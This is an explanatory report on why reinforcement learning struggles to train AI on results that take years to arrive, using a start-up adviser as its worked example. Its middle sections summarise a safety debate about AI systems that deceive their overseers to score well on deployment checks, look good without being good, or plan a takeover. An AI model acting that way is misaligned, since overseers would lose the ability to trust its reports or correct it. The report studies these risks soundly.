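# Why AI cannot simply be trained on results that take years to arrive

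## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system tries something, receives a score for the result, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers have used it to build programs that play Go and chess at expert level, and they also use it on language models, for example to improve their coding. It suits tasks that can be scored quickly, such as Go, where a computer playing against itself can finish and score a game within minutes. But many of the decisions people most want help with, such as a company's strategy, a public health policy or the choice of a career, take years to turn out well or badly. Several writers on AI safety have argued that developers can't just wait for such results and train on them, though they agree much less on whether that is good news.

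### How reinforcement learning works

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes a description of the situation as input and outputs a probability for each available action.

Training repeats one loop. The system makes a complete attempt at a task, drawing each action from those probabilities. One such attempt, from the first action to the reward, is an episode. The reward is a number for how well the attempt went, perhaps 1 for a won game and 0 for a lost one. A training program then alters the weights slightly, and the system starts the next episode with the altered policy. In a simple version of the method, which researchers call policy gradient, the alteration is:

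change in weights = step size × (reward − average reward) × (direction that makes this episode's actions more probable)

Training makes everything the system did in an episode slightly more likely next time if the episode went better than usual, and less likely if it went worse. Even blunders become more likely if the system happened to win the game. The method can't distinguish good moves from bad within one episode, but it can over a great many, because good moves turn up more often in wins and blunders more often in losses. This averaging is the method's basic answer to the problem of credit assignment, which means working out how much each earlier action contributed to a later result. The method therefore needs many episodes, and it needs them in sequence, since each round of changes starts from the policy that the previous round produced.

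### Training on results and training on plans

Suppose a developer wants an AI that sets strategy for new companies. The AI would decide what to build first, whom to hire, when to raise money and when to drop a product that isn't selling. Each company counts as a success or a failure five years after its founding.

The developer could wait the five years and reward the AI for each success. This is outcome-based training, which changes a system according to how well its actions turned out, without judging how it chose them. The developer could instead ask an experienced investor to read the AI's plan and reasoning this week, and reward the AI when the investor finds them sound. This is process-based training, which changes a system according to how good its reasoning or plan looks to a supervisor before anyone knows the result.

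Ought, a research organisation working on AI tools for reasoning, drew this contrast in April 2022 and illustrated it with two versions of an AI business adviser. One learns from business returns and comes to favour decisions that look good in hindsight. The other imitates decisions that a human supervisor, using AI tools to help check them, judges good in advance. A mixed version imitates people's advance judgement but leaves the choice between several equally promising options to a predictor of long-term returns whose workings nobody inspects.

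Outcome-based training can ignore reasoning entirely. MuZero, one of Ought's examples, learned Go, chess and shogi with no human games to copy and no built-in rules. Training tunes all its networks together for reward, so the network that predicts the state after each move need not represent the game in a way a person could follow, even though it looks like a model of the game.

Writers use these terms differently. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) separates "output-focused" from "process-focused" evaluation. The output is the piece of work itself, such as a string theory textbook that an evaluator reads and tries to follow. Checking the reputation of the professors who wrote it, or the peer review it received, would be process-focused. An investor who reads a business plan is therefore doing output-focused evaluation in Carlsmith's sense. But a developer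 who trains an AI on that investor's verdict is doing process-based training, because no one yet knows how the company will do.

### Long tasks and slow results

People often call all of these tasks "long-horizon", but the term covers two different things. Strictly, a task's horizon is the number of steps or decisions between its start and its result. Feedback delay is the calendar time between an action and the result that decides its reward. A game of Go can run to more than two hundred moves, so its horizon is long, but its feedback delay is only minutes. Someone who buys a share and waits ten years to learn whether it was a good choice has made only one decision. Ought's list of long-horizon tasks includes forecasting over several decades, though the forecaster may give a single number and then wait.

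Extra steps mainly make credit assignment harder, while extra delay mainly reduces the number of training rounds and gives the world time to change. The remedies also differ, because faster computers shorten the wait for a game of Go, however many moves it has, but don't make a company develop sooner. The start-up adviser faces both problems, with perhaps hundreds of decisions per company and five years before the outcome is scored.

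Some results never arrive, however long anyone waits. An archaeologist dates the oldest stone tools from the sediment around them, and nobody will ever be able to check that estimate against the actual date someone made the tool. A police force can count only the crimes that people report. The start-up case has a little of this problem too, because after five years the developer knows how a company did under the strategy it followed but never finds out how it would have done under another.

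### The argument

For an AI like the start-up adviser, the argument runs:

1. Each episode takes years, so the developer gets few of them.
2. The world changes while the episodes run, which makes old results a worse guide to what works now. This change is drift.
3. A result that follows hundreds of decisions, and a good deal of luck, doesn't show which decisions earned it.
4. So training directly on the late result is impractical.
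5. So developers train on substitutes that they can have sooner.

One substitute is a proxy, an early measurement such as first-year sales that stands in for the result that matters. A developer might also use records of past companies, a simulator that computes years of business in minutes, imitation of what good founders did, or the investor's judgment of the plan.

Solving one of the three problems doesn't solve the others. A very rich developer could found 10,000 companies at once and have 10,000 results five years later. That is a fair amount of data, but it provides only one round of training, and the policy learns how to succeed in the market of five years ago.

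The argument doesn't apply to some tasks. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo gives emotional manipulation as an example in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (2021). Plenty of people can give detailed feedback on it, manipulating one person depends little on the rest of the world, and human psychology is stable enough that the data doesn't go out of date. This exception is awkward because manipulation is one of the skills a cautious developer would least want an AI to acquire.

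Ngo was responding to a story by another researcher, Paul Christiano, in which AI systems trained by trial and error on easily measured goals gradually take control of society's direction. The harms in that story seemed to Ngo to need planning over months or years, and it is unclear how anyone would train an AI on, for example, whether a certain kind of extortion leads to an arrest a few months later. In the comments under the post, Ngo argued more generally that trial and error is very difficult on real-world tasks with slow feedback, so developers will probably train reasoning skills on tasks with fast feedback and hope that the skills transfer. Ngo later added a note that the post had misread Christiano, who hadn't meant to describe only narrow systems, but the point about slow feedback doesn't depend on that reading.

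The argument's fourth step, that training on long-term results is impractical, is a judgement on which informed people differ. For tasks such as policy-making and multi-decade forecasting, Ought described gathering outcome data as "somewhere between expensive and impossible". Carlsmith uses an example close to the start-up adviser, a business strategy rewarded according to whether it made money. His claim is milder: such training can take a lot of time that working in parallel can't shorten, and the data can be scarce. Christiano summed up Ngo's position as the claim that consequences over usefully long periods would be far too expensive to train on, and gave that claim roughly even odds. The fourth step covers only training on the results themselves, so an AI could still become good at five-year strategy in some other way.

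People who accept all five steps still disagree about what they imply for safety. One view is that the resulting systems are safer. An AI rewarded only on short tasks may be bad at the years of planning that seizing power would take, or may have no beyond-episode goals, meaning goals about what happens after the period that training rewards. The computer scientist Boaz Barak offered a cautious version of this argument in a reply to Jonathan Uesato. As the training horizon grows, the learning signal fades and data becomes scarcer, so the most economical horizon could, for a long time, stay far below what planning a takeover requires.

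On the other view, the systems are only less competent at tasks where feedback is slow. Fast feedback is available for holding people's attention, persuading them in short conversations and designing toxic molecules. Ought worries that AI will improve quickly at these while it lags at policy, long-range planning and research on AI safety itself. The shortfall in planning might not last. Christiano thought there were many plausible ways for a system to get from planning over 100 days to planning over 10,000, and feared that many of them would leave it with goals close to the easily measured ones from training.

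### Feedback for training and feedback for judging

A result that comes too late to train on can still be useful. In the exchange with Christiano, Ngo distinguished measurements that are easy enough to use as a training signal (type one) from those that are only easy enough to show whether a deployed AI is doing a good job (type two). This report calls them training feedback and deployment feedback. Deployment feedback covers whatever a developer uses to decide whether to release a system and, as Ngo added, whatever might make the developer withdraw it after it has been running for a while.

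Deployment feedback may be far more expensive than training feedback. Another commenter in the thread, jon_crescent, suggested that it could be 1,000 to 10,000 times more expensive, because a developer needs it once, whereas training needs enough judgements to adjust the weights repeatedly. As an invented example, $10 million would buy either 10,000 training judgements at $1,000 each or a single $10 million investigation. The ratio is a guess, but Ngo imagined feedback on at least as large a scale, with whole academic disciplines in which thousands of people spend years studying the effects of the most powerful AIs. The comparison should also include time, which Ngo admitted not knowing how to convert into cost. For the start-up adviser, $1,000 might pay for an investor to spend an afternoon on the plan. The five-year record of the first hundred companies it advised is no use for steering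 thousands of small adjustments, but it is quite good for deciding whether to keep using the adviser.

Ngo concluded from this that the five-year record remains a fair test of an adviser trained on investors' ratings. Such an adviser may well have learned to write what investors like to read, but it has had no practice at making a failed company look like a success five years on. The exception would be an AI that deceives its overseers on purpose. Ngo expected that badly aligned systems that did well on deployment feedback would mostly do so by deception, but found it hard to picture one that would deceive in this way without also trying to take over directly.

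Christiano accepted the distinction but thought the gap was much smaller, partly because it seemed feasible to collect enough past one-year plans to be useful. He also pointed out that deployment feedback is by definition a developer's best estimate of what the developer cares about. Developers will therefore try several training methods and keep whichever produces systems that score well on that feedback, and a system can score well by seeming good to people even when it isn't.

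As jon_crescent laid it out, the disagreement is about whether deployment feedback is closer to training feedback or to what people want. If it is closer to training feedback, a good score in deployment is weak evidence that a system does what people want, because a system that has learned to pursue training feedback will score well in deployment either way. This is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its purpose once someone optimises for it. If deployment feedback is closer to what people want, developers are selecting on it only weakly and it stays informative. Christiano imagined training on human evaluations made after one week and judging deployment by evaluations made after one year, when the evaluation people care about comes after a hundred years. He thought this was more favourable than the real situation, and still saw a significant chance of systems that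 hold up for a year but not indefinitely.

Ngo again answered by pointing to slowness, arguing that almost all human optimisation comes from deliberate design plus quick trial and error over days or weeks, and very little from trials that last a year. A developer who runs five versions of the start-up adviser for five years and keeps the best has made one choice among five. That choice influences the adviser much less than thousands of adjustments based on investors' ratings would, although it still favours whichever version looks most successful.

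## Few episodes and a changing world

A developer who wants more five-year results can start more companies at once, which costs money, or collect results for longer. Collecting for longer makes the average result older, and so a worse guide to the present. It therefore makes sense to consider the shortage of episodes and changes in the world together.

### Parallel companies and successive rounds

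Suppose the developer gives the start-up adviser 1,000 companies to run side by side, at $1 million each. After five years, the developer has spent $1 billion and has 1,000 results. It adjusts the policy, spends another $1 billion on 1,000 new companies, and gets their results at the end of year ten, which makes two rounds of learning from results in ten years.

A bigger batch of companies makes each adjustment more reliable, but the adviser still has to wait for another batch to build on what it has learned. Suppose it learns from the first thousand companies that they do better if they charge customers from the first day. It can then learn from the second thousand which prices work. It won't learn how to keep the large customers those prices attract until the third thousand companies' results arrive in year fifteen.

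Spreading the foundings out doesn't lengthen the chain of lessons that build on earlier lessons. If the developer founds 200 companies every year, results arrive every year from the fifth onward, and the policy can change each time. But a company founded in year seven can draw only on results from companies founded in year two or earlier, which were founded before there were any results to learn from.

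Mathematics is different because a computer can check a formal proof immediately. According to Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the theorem-proving program AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. At a thousand companies a year, the start-up adviser would need 100,000 years and $100 trillion to collect as many episodes. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* lists founding a company, leading a political campaign and fighting a war as things an AI in a data center can't practise a billion times a day.

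### How much one result can teach

Information theory puts a ceiling on what a training program can learn from a result. The unit is the bit, which is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a fraction p of companies succeed, the average information in one result is:

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

If one company in ten succeeds, a success provides 3.3 bits of information and a failure only 0.15, because failure is the expected result. The average is 0.47 bits per company. A thousand companies, at a total cost of a billion dollars, therefore provide at most 470 bits, or about 59 characters of plain text.

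Even that information is mostly about luck. If a good strategy succeeds 15% of the time and a bad one 5%, and the developer doesn't know which is which, one company's result provides only about 0.02 bits of information about which is better. The developer would need results from roughly 150 companies under each strategy to tell them apart reliably, so a thousand companies would be enough to compare about six strategies. That is useful if the developer already has six strategies to choose from, but it is far too little to teach a neural network business from scratch. It is harder to say how much it would improve a network that already knows a lot about business.

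Toby Ord, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), did a similar calculation for language models. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Each token provides up to 16 bits of information at the start and about 3 bits for most of the process. Reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task provides at most one bit for a whole attempt, and only when the model succeeds half the time. Ord assumed that an attempt at a hard reasoning problem takes 10,000 tokens, which gives less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. For software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, Ord guessed a million tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. Ord quotes Steve Newman as saying that month-long projects would provide "one bit of learning per month".

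By the same measure, the 470 bits from the thousand companies equal what a model gets from about 160 tokens of ordinary text, or a medium-length paragraph.

Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and a model may learn far less in either kind of training. Bits also differ in value. Someone who wants a task done nearly always cares whether it succeeded, but hardly anyone cares about the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. This difference matters a good deal in the start-up case, because a billion-dollar paragraph about which strategies failed may contain something that no amount of ordinary text does.

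Ord's companion paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimated from OpenAI's benchmark data that developers need about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computing while it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. Epoch may well be right, but the price of computing has little bearing on a five-year wait for results.

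The developer could get more information from each company by scoring it on profits instead of plain success or failure, or by sorting companies into eight equally common grades. Each grade would carry 3 bits, more than six times 0.47. Ord makes the same point, noting that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could use more than a few. Much of the fine detail in a company's valuation is noise. Grading also wouldn't add any rounds or make the results fresher, because the grade would arrive on the same day as a pass or fail.

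### Cotra's effective horizon

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) was an earlier attempt to estimate the cost of slow feedback. It tried to predict when training a "transformative" AI, one that greatly speeds up economic growth, would become affordable. The estimate depended heavily on the effective horizon length, Cotra's term for how much data a model must process, on average, before a training program can tell with a given level of confidence whether a small change has made the model better or worse.

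That isn't quite the length of the task. A long wait for consequences makes the effective horizon longer, but so do luck, infrequent feedback and rare situations that matter a lot. Cotra measured it in subjective seconds, meaning seconds of experience for a model working at human pace. The formula is:

training computation = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of calculations the model does per subjective second, and H is the effective horizon. The model needs K·P^α horizons' worth of experience, which grows with P, its number of adjustable weights. Doubling H doubles the computation needed for training.

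Cotra worked through the case of a fairly small model that learns to pick up new video games as quickly as a person can. A person needs hours to get good at an unfamiliar game, so Cotra took H as one hour, or 3,600 seconds. F was 10¹¹, K was 1,700 and α was 0.8. With 3 billion weights, the model needs about 65 billion horizons, and the total is about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, or $200 million at the price Cotra assumed. (The calculation as printed has 10¹¹ where the number of weights should be, but the total matches 3 billion.)

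Replacing the hour with five years multiplies everything by nearly 44,000. The cost would be almost $9 trillion, for 65 billion companies. Computing has become much cheaper since 2020, so the dollar figure is out of date, but the number of companies doesn't depend on the price of chips.

Cotra treated calendar time as a separate obstacle. Training in real time would take too long when horizons last several years, so the model would have to run much faster than a person. In a few hours of real time, it might spend a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel, but this approach does not work for start-ups.

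Cotra thought any effective horizon from one second to several years was plausible, and gave reasons why it might be much shorter than the task. In one invented example, a simulated body first has to learn to move, which is complicated but gives quick feedback. It then has to keep moving left for 10,000 steps to earn a reward. The second lesson has an enormous horizon, but "keep going left" is so simple that a few examples would be enough to learn it. The average horizon over everything the model has to learn could therefore be close to one step. Something like this may have happened with the video game Dota. A match lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program played strongly with a horizon of only about two minutes, largely because its excellent fast combat made up for mediocre strategy over the whole match.

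Most of a start-up adviser's work could be like the fast combat, since a job advert or a revised sales pitch gets a response within days. An AI might then have to learn only a small part of the job from the five-year result, though there is no particular reason to expect that part to be as simple as "keep going left".

A researcher at Epoch later examined whether horizon length predicts how much compute training takes. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* describes running a company as a task with feedback loops of months or years, giving it a horizon up to a hundred million times longer than that of balancing a pole on one hand. But it tentatively concludes that the formula can't be used for practical predictions. Nobody has a good way to measure a task's horizon, and a naive calculation overestimates the compute needed because developers can do most of the training on quick tasks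 and only a little on the slow one. Theory mildly favours the hypothesis when a model is trained directly on the slow task, but the experimental evidence is inconclusive.

Cotra's forecast is also out of date. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports an analysis that found Cotra had underestimated the annual growth of effective computing power. So computing power constrained slow tasks less than it seemed to in 2020.

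### What theory predicts about late results

The mathematics of learning from late results gives a more precise account of when delay only hinders learning and when it prevents it. The basic problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. In each round, a learner picks one of several options and receives a reward. Regret is the total reward the best single option would have earned, minus what the learner earned. A good method keeps regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

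Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) showed in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* that delay adds a fixed amount to the regret in a stable setting, where each option's rewards always follow the same probabilities, but multiplies it in an adversarial setting, where rewards can follow any pattern, including one designed to mislead the learner.

Their method for the adversarial setting shows where the multiplication comes from. It keeps several copies of an ordinary learner and gives each new decision to a copy that isn't waiting for a result. No copy ever experiences a delay, but each one sees only a fraction of the decisions. If up to G results are outstanding at any time, the method needs G + 1 copies, and if the ordinary learner's regret after n rounds is at most f(n), then the regret of the whole group is at most:

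(G + 1) × f(n / (G + 1))

For many methods, f(n) grows with the square root of n, so the bound becomes √(G + 1) times larger. Suppose the start-up developer founds 1,000 companies a year, one after another. With a five-year delay, 5,000 results are always outstanding, and the bound is about 71 times larger.

The delay does much less harm in the stable setting. Roughly, the adviser runs the first 5,000 companies without learning from any results, and after that it learns almost as if there were no delay. If the best strategy succeeds 15% of the time and the average candidate 10%, the delay causes about 250 more companies to fail. That is a lot of failures, but the developer bears this loss only once.

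Later work has improved the adversarial result for bandits. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives the best achievable regret, apart from constant factors, as √(TK) + √(total delay), where T is the number of rounds, K is the number of options and the total delay is the sum of the waits for every result. Delay adds to regret here too, but the added part keeps growing with the number of rounds. For 10,000 companies and ten strategies, the first term is about 316 and the delay term about 7,000. These figures describe the worst case. A market is less hostile than that, but the payoffs of its strategies aren't fixed either.

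### What theory predicts about a changing world

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, studied an intermediate case, where rewards change but only by a limited amount. In their model, results arrive immediately. They compare the learner with someone who always knows the best option at that moment, a harder standard than the best single option for the whole run. To measure change, they take the largest change in any option's average reward from each round to the next and add these up over the whole run. They call this total V.

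The best regret any learner can guarantee is then of the order of (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), compared with √T in a stable world. If the world keeps changing at a steady rate, V grows in proportion to T and so does regret, which means the learner keeps losing at the same average rate forever.

The proof considers a case in which time is divided into batches, and in each batch one option, chosen at random, is slightly better than the rest. The difference is too small for a learner to detect reliably before the batch ends. The better option is then chosen at random again, so observations from the last batch are no help. Besbes and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma as one between remembering and forgetting. Keeping old observations reduces the noise in a learner's estimates but increases the risk that those estimates are out of date.

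Slow change does fairly little harm when feedback is immediate. If success rates move by one percentage point a year, V is 0.1 over ten years. For 10,000 companies and ten strategies, the formula then gives about 460, leaving out constants, compared with 316 in a stable world.

Delay is much more harmful when the world is also changing. In *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, Vernade, György and Mann (2020) point out that if the world changes abruptly at intervals as short as the feedback delay, every result is out of date when it arrives and learning is impossible. More generally, they prove that a learner that relies only on the final result can be made to suffer the full loss from the delay again after every change. For the adviser, that loss is on the order of 5,000 companies each time, so a single upheaval halfway through the ten years could extend it to all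 10,000.

They also ran simulations with 8,000 rounds, three abrupt changes and delays of 100, 500 or 1,000 rounds. With long delays, even a learner that knew exactly when each change happened and restarted each time kept losing at a steady rate. Their method did better by using signals that arrive early.

### How much drift costs

A rough formula combines these factors for the start-up adviser. Suppose the developer wants to estimate a strategy's chance of success for a company founded today. Each result takes D years to arrive, n results arrive each year, and the developer uses those that arrived in the last W years. The strategy's true chance of success changes by a constant amount b each year.

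There are two sources of error. The first is luck. If single results vary around their average with variance σ², the average of nW results has a variance of σ²/(nW), which shrinks as data accumulates. The other is age. The newest result concerns a company founded D years ago and the oldest one founded D + W years ago, so the average age is D + W/2, and by now the truth has moved by b × (D + W/2). Adding the variance to the square of this gives:

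squared error ≈ σ²/(nW) + b²(D + W/2)²

If a tenth of companies succeed, σ² is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With 1,000 results a year and a one-year window, the typical error from luck is √(0.09/1,000), or about 0.0095. With a five-year delay and a drift of one percentage point a year (b = 0.01), the error from drift is 0.01 × 5.5 = 0.055, nearly six times as much. The table gives some variations, with errors in percentage points.

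| Companies a year | Window | Delay | Error from luck | Error from drift | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 5 years | 0.95 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| 100,000 | 1 year | 5 years | 0.09 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 5 years | 5 years | 0.42 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 1 year | 0.95 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 1 month | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Using a hundred times as many companies costs $100 billion a year but barely reduces the error. A longer window increases it. A shorter one would help slightly, but even the best length here, about five months, only brings the combined error down to 5.4 points. No choice of n and W can get it below b × D, which is 5 points. When a typical strategy succeeds 10% of the time, an error of 5 points is large enough that we could confuse a good strategy with a mediocre one.

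The formula is simple, and some of what it leaves out helps the developer. If every strategy's chance of success falls by one percentage point a year, perhaps because investors have become stingier, the ranking of strategies doesn't change and the adviser still picks the right one. Drift does harm when it changes the ranking. If strategy A was three points better than B five years ago, and B has gained one point a year relative to A since then, B is now two points better, but the results arriving now still show A ahead.

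A developer who notices a steady trend can also project it forward and remove much of the error, but real trends are less steady. If the yearly changes are independent and equally likely to go up or down, with a typical size of one point, there is no trend to project. Some of the changes cancel out, so the error from drift is smaller, about 2.3 points. That is still more than twice the error from luck, and founding more companies doesn't reduce it either.

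### Results for a policy that nobody uses any more

The adviser changes as well as the market. By the time a five-year result arrives, the developer will almost certainly have retired the model that produced it. A five-year trial of OpenAI's first GPT model, starting in 2018, would have finished in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4. Ord attributes much of the progress between the two models to a millionfold increase in pre-training. The trial would have shown how companies fare with advice from a program that struggled to write a coherent page, but it would have revealed little about the value of GPT-4's advice.

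In principle the developer could still train the new model on the old one's results, but the basic method would reward actions that did better than the old model's average. Such an action may still be worse than what the new model would have done anyway, and rewarding it would then make the new model worse. The new model will also make mistakes that the old one never had the chance to make, and the old results contain no information about those. By then the results are historical records, which can still be useful but don't come from trial and error by the system in training.

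The developer could avoid the mismatch by keeping the same model for decades and updating it every five years. A company seems very unlikely to do that while its competitors release new models several times a year.

### Where the world holds still

Some slow results don't go out of date. How a drug affects people's bones over five years depends mostly on biology, which will be much the same in the next decade. In such a domain, b is close to zero and only the error from luck is left, which the developer can reduce by spending more or by waiting, since old results remain valid. The theory for stable settings applies, and the delay sets the developer back only once. The argument that late results are stale therefore doesn't hold for long-term tasks in general, though the method would still be slow in these domains, because the developer would get only two rounds in ten years.

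Business strategy probably has both lasting and changing parts. Companies in every decade fail when they run out of cash, while the best way to find customers online can change within a couple of years. Vernade and colleagues build their model on a similar split. They let a book's popularity rise and fall, but assume that someone who has downloaded it is always equally likely to read it. A learner that could separate the two parts of strategy could keep its old data for the lasting part. But a company's success or failure after five years reflects both at once.

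Better learning methods might also need far fewer episodes. Cotra notes that professional players of games such as Dota usually train for a few years, while OpenAI's program played the equivalent of 7,000 years, so there is plenty of room for improvement. Some human founders are very good at running companies, though few have run more than a handful. This is a serious objection to the first premise, which is as much about how many episodes current methods need as about the world. It is a weaker objection to the second, because even a perfect learner that had only five-year-old results would need some other source of knowledge about what has changed since.

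Silver and Sutton are more hopeful about learning over long periods. They expect future agents to learn continuously from long streams of experience, adapting over months or years as people do, with rewards that come from the world rather than from a human judge's opinion. Their examples include a health assistant that follows someone's sleep and activity, and a language tutor that uses exam results. In both cases the goal is distant, but useful signals arrive every day or every few months, so the agent can adjust many times along the way. This could work well where good intermediate signals exist, but it doesn't shorten the wait when the agent can learn only from the final result.

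### How long training episodes are now

Companies seem to be training AI on much longer tasks than they used to, though nothing close to five years. Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, said in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that developers won't do reinforcement learning over one-year attempts, and put the limit at "a week or a month at most". The episode's written summary mentions only a week. Shah was speaking for himself, in an argument about what goals such training would produce, and his limit is more a rough expectation than a measurement.

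OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model the company trained for long-running tasks, and refers to models whose actions may unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks". That is how long such models may work when people use them, and their training episodes may well be shorter.

Even a week is slow for reinforcement learning. If each round must wait for the last to finish, week-long episodes allow 52 rounds a year and month-long ones only 12. Overlapping the episodes keeps the computers busy, but then each adjustment relies on attempts by a slightly older policy, which is the start-up developer's problem on a smaller scale. *The Scale Problem in AI*, a forum post written when episodes were far shorter, suggested that the timescale on which developers can train might eventually grow only in proportion to the time that has passed, because collecting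 data on a longer timescale takes proportionally longer. The post added that this wasn't yet the tightest constraint. It could become so with month-long episodes, since a six-month training run would fit only six rounds without overlap.

How much an AI can do in a month-long training episode depends on the task. In software or mathematics, it may get through what would take a person years. If it is running a start-up, though, it has to wait for customers to decide whether to buy, so the episode covers only a month of their decisions.

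## Which of many decisions earned the result

Suppose the developer had plenty of companies and a market that never changed. The start-up adviser makes 300 decisions for one of those companies, and in year five the founders sell it at a large profit. Some decisions helped, some did harm, and probably most made little difference, but the developer has only one result to judge them all by.

### Noise in the basic method

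For an episode with T actions, the basic policy-gradient rule estimates the best change to the weights as:

estimate = (R − b) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

R is the final reward and b is the average reward. Each g is a score term, the direction to move the weights to make that one action more probable. Formally, it is the gradient of the logarithm of the action's probability. The same number, R − b, multiplies every score term, regardless of how useful the action was.

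The estimate is right only on average. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how noisy it is in a single episode. In hard problems, any one action has little correlation with the final reward, so the variance of the estimate is roughly the variance of the reward times the variance of the sum of the score terms. Those terms are uncorrelated, so the variance of the estimate grows nearly in proportion to T.

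Suppose one of the adviser's decisions is a choice between two prices. It picks each half the time, and the better price raises a company's chance of success from 9.5% to 10.5%. If a single weight controls the choice, the score term is +0.5 for one price and −0.5 for the other. The signal, meaning the average push towards the better price, is 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025. When one company in ten succeeds, results have a standard deviation of 0.3, so the noise from one company is about 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, or 60 times the signal.

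In a neural network, though, the same weights affect many decisions. If this weight also controls 99 other choices that have no effect on success, the noise rises tenfold to 1.5, while the signal from the pricing decision stays at 0.0025. The developer would then need 360,000 companies to bring the noise down to the size of the signal, compared with 3,600 if the weight controlled only the pricing decision.

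The method is much better at learning general habits than at finding the one decision that mattered. If answering customers promptly helps a little at each of 100 decisions, the 100 signals add up while the noise grows only tenfold.

Developers can reduce the noise by discounting, which means giving an action less credit for rewards that come long after it. This works well when actions have short-lived effects, as in many Atari games. But Salimans and colleagues point out that discounting biases the estimate when the effects last, and a start-up adviser is supposed to care about lasting effects.

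With evolution strategies, the training program makes one random change to the weights before each episode and keeps it until the end. Because there is only one random draw per episode, the noise from these draws doesn't grow with the number of actions. Using 1,440 parallel workers, researchers trained a simulated human figure to walk in under ten minutes, although on most Atari games the method needed three to ten times as much data to match a standard one. For start-ups, this would mean giving each company a slightly different adviser and seeing which advisers do well, without working out which decisions were responsible, but each test would still require a whole company and five years.

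### Testing a single decision

A randomised trial gives a sense of how many companies the developer would need. Half of them follow some piece of advice, the other half don't, and the developer compares success rates after five years. The standard approximation is:

companies in each half ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the usual success rate and d is how much the advice changes it. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If p is 10% and the advice adds one percentage point, each half of the trial needs about 14,000 companies. At $1 million per company, the trial costs $28 billion. If the advice adds a tenth of a point, each half needs about 1.4 million companies, and the trial costs $2.8 trillion.

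One percentage point is a large effect for a single decision, since it means a tenth more companies succeed. Most of the 300 decisions presumably matter less. The number of companies needed to detect an effect of size d grows with 1/d², so if a job has ten times as many decisions, each with a tenth of the effect, finding the good ones takes a hundred times as many companies.

The developer can test all 300 decisions in one trial with the same 28,000 companies if the adviser randomises each decision independently. But with a 5% false-alarm rate, about 15 decisions would look important even if none of them mattered. The trial would also measure only each decision's average effect, and a low price may help a company whose product is cheap to make but ruin one whose product is expensive.

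### Rewarding progress before the end

In the interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the case of a start-up that pays off once, after about ten years. Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for their work on reinforcement learning, answered that this is "something we know very well" and that the basis of the solution is temporal-difference (TD) learning. Barto told Communications of the ACM, in *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, that he and Sutton designed the method for delayed rewards. It comes from a theory of animal learning in which anything that predicts a reward starts to act as a reward itself.

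TD learning relies on a value function, which is learned and estimates partway through a task how well the task will end. In Sutton's chess example, capturing a piece raises the predicted chance of winning, and that increase immediately reinforces the capture. Likewise, a founder who makes progress becomes more confident of reaching the ten-year goal, and that increase in confidence reinforces the steps that led to it.

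For the start-up adviser, the first year might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Decision | Predicted success before | Predicted success after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge customers from the first day | 10% | 13% | +3 points |
| Hire a large sales team | 13% | 11% | −2 points |
| Drop the weaker product | 11% | 18% | +7 points |

Over the company's whole life, the changes in the prediction add up to the final result minus the first prediction. That total is +90 points for a success and −10 for a failure. The basic method assigns the whole total to every decision, while TD learning divides it among them.

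The value function learns in much the same way. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, contrasts TD learning with Monte Carlo methods, which wait for the end of the episode before they correct any prediction. TD learning waits only until the next step:

new V(now) = V(now) + α × [reward + V(next) − V(now)]

V is the predicted result from a position, and α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If companies in one position keep ending up in better ones a month later, the prediction for the first position rises.

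Judging each decision by the change in the value function's prediction, rather than by the final result, can reduce the noise. If the value function is accurate and luck comes in equal amounts at each of 100 steps, each change in the prediction has a hundredth of the variance of the final result. A trial that needed 14,000 companies in each half would then need about 140 in each.

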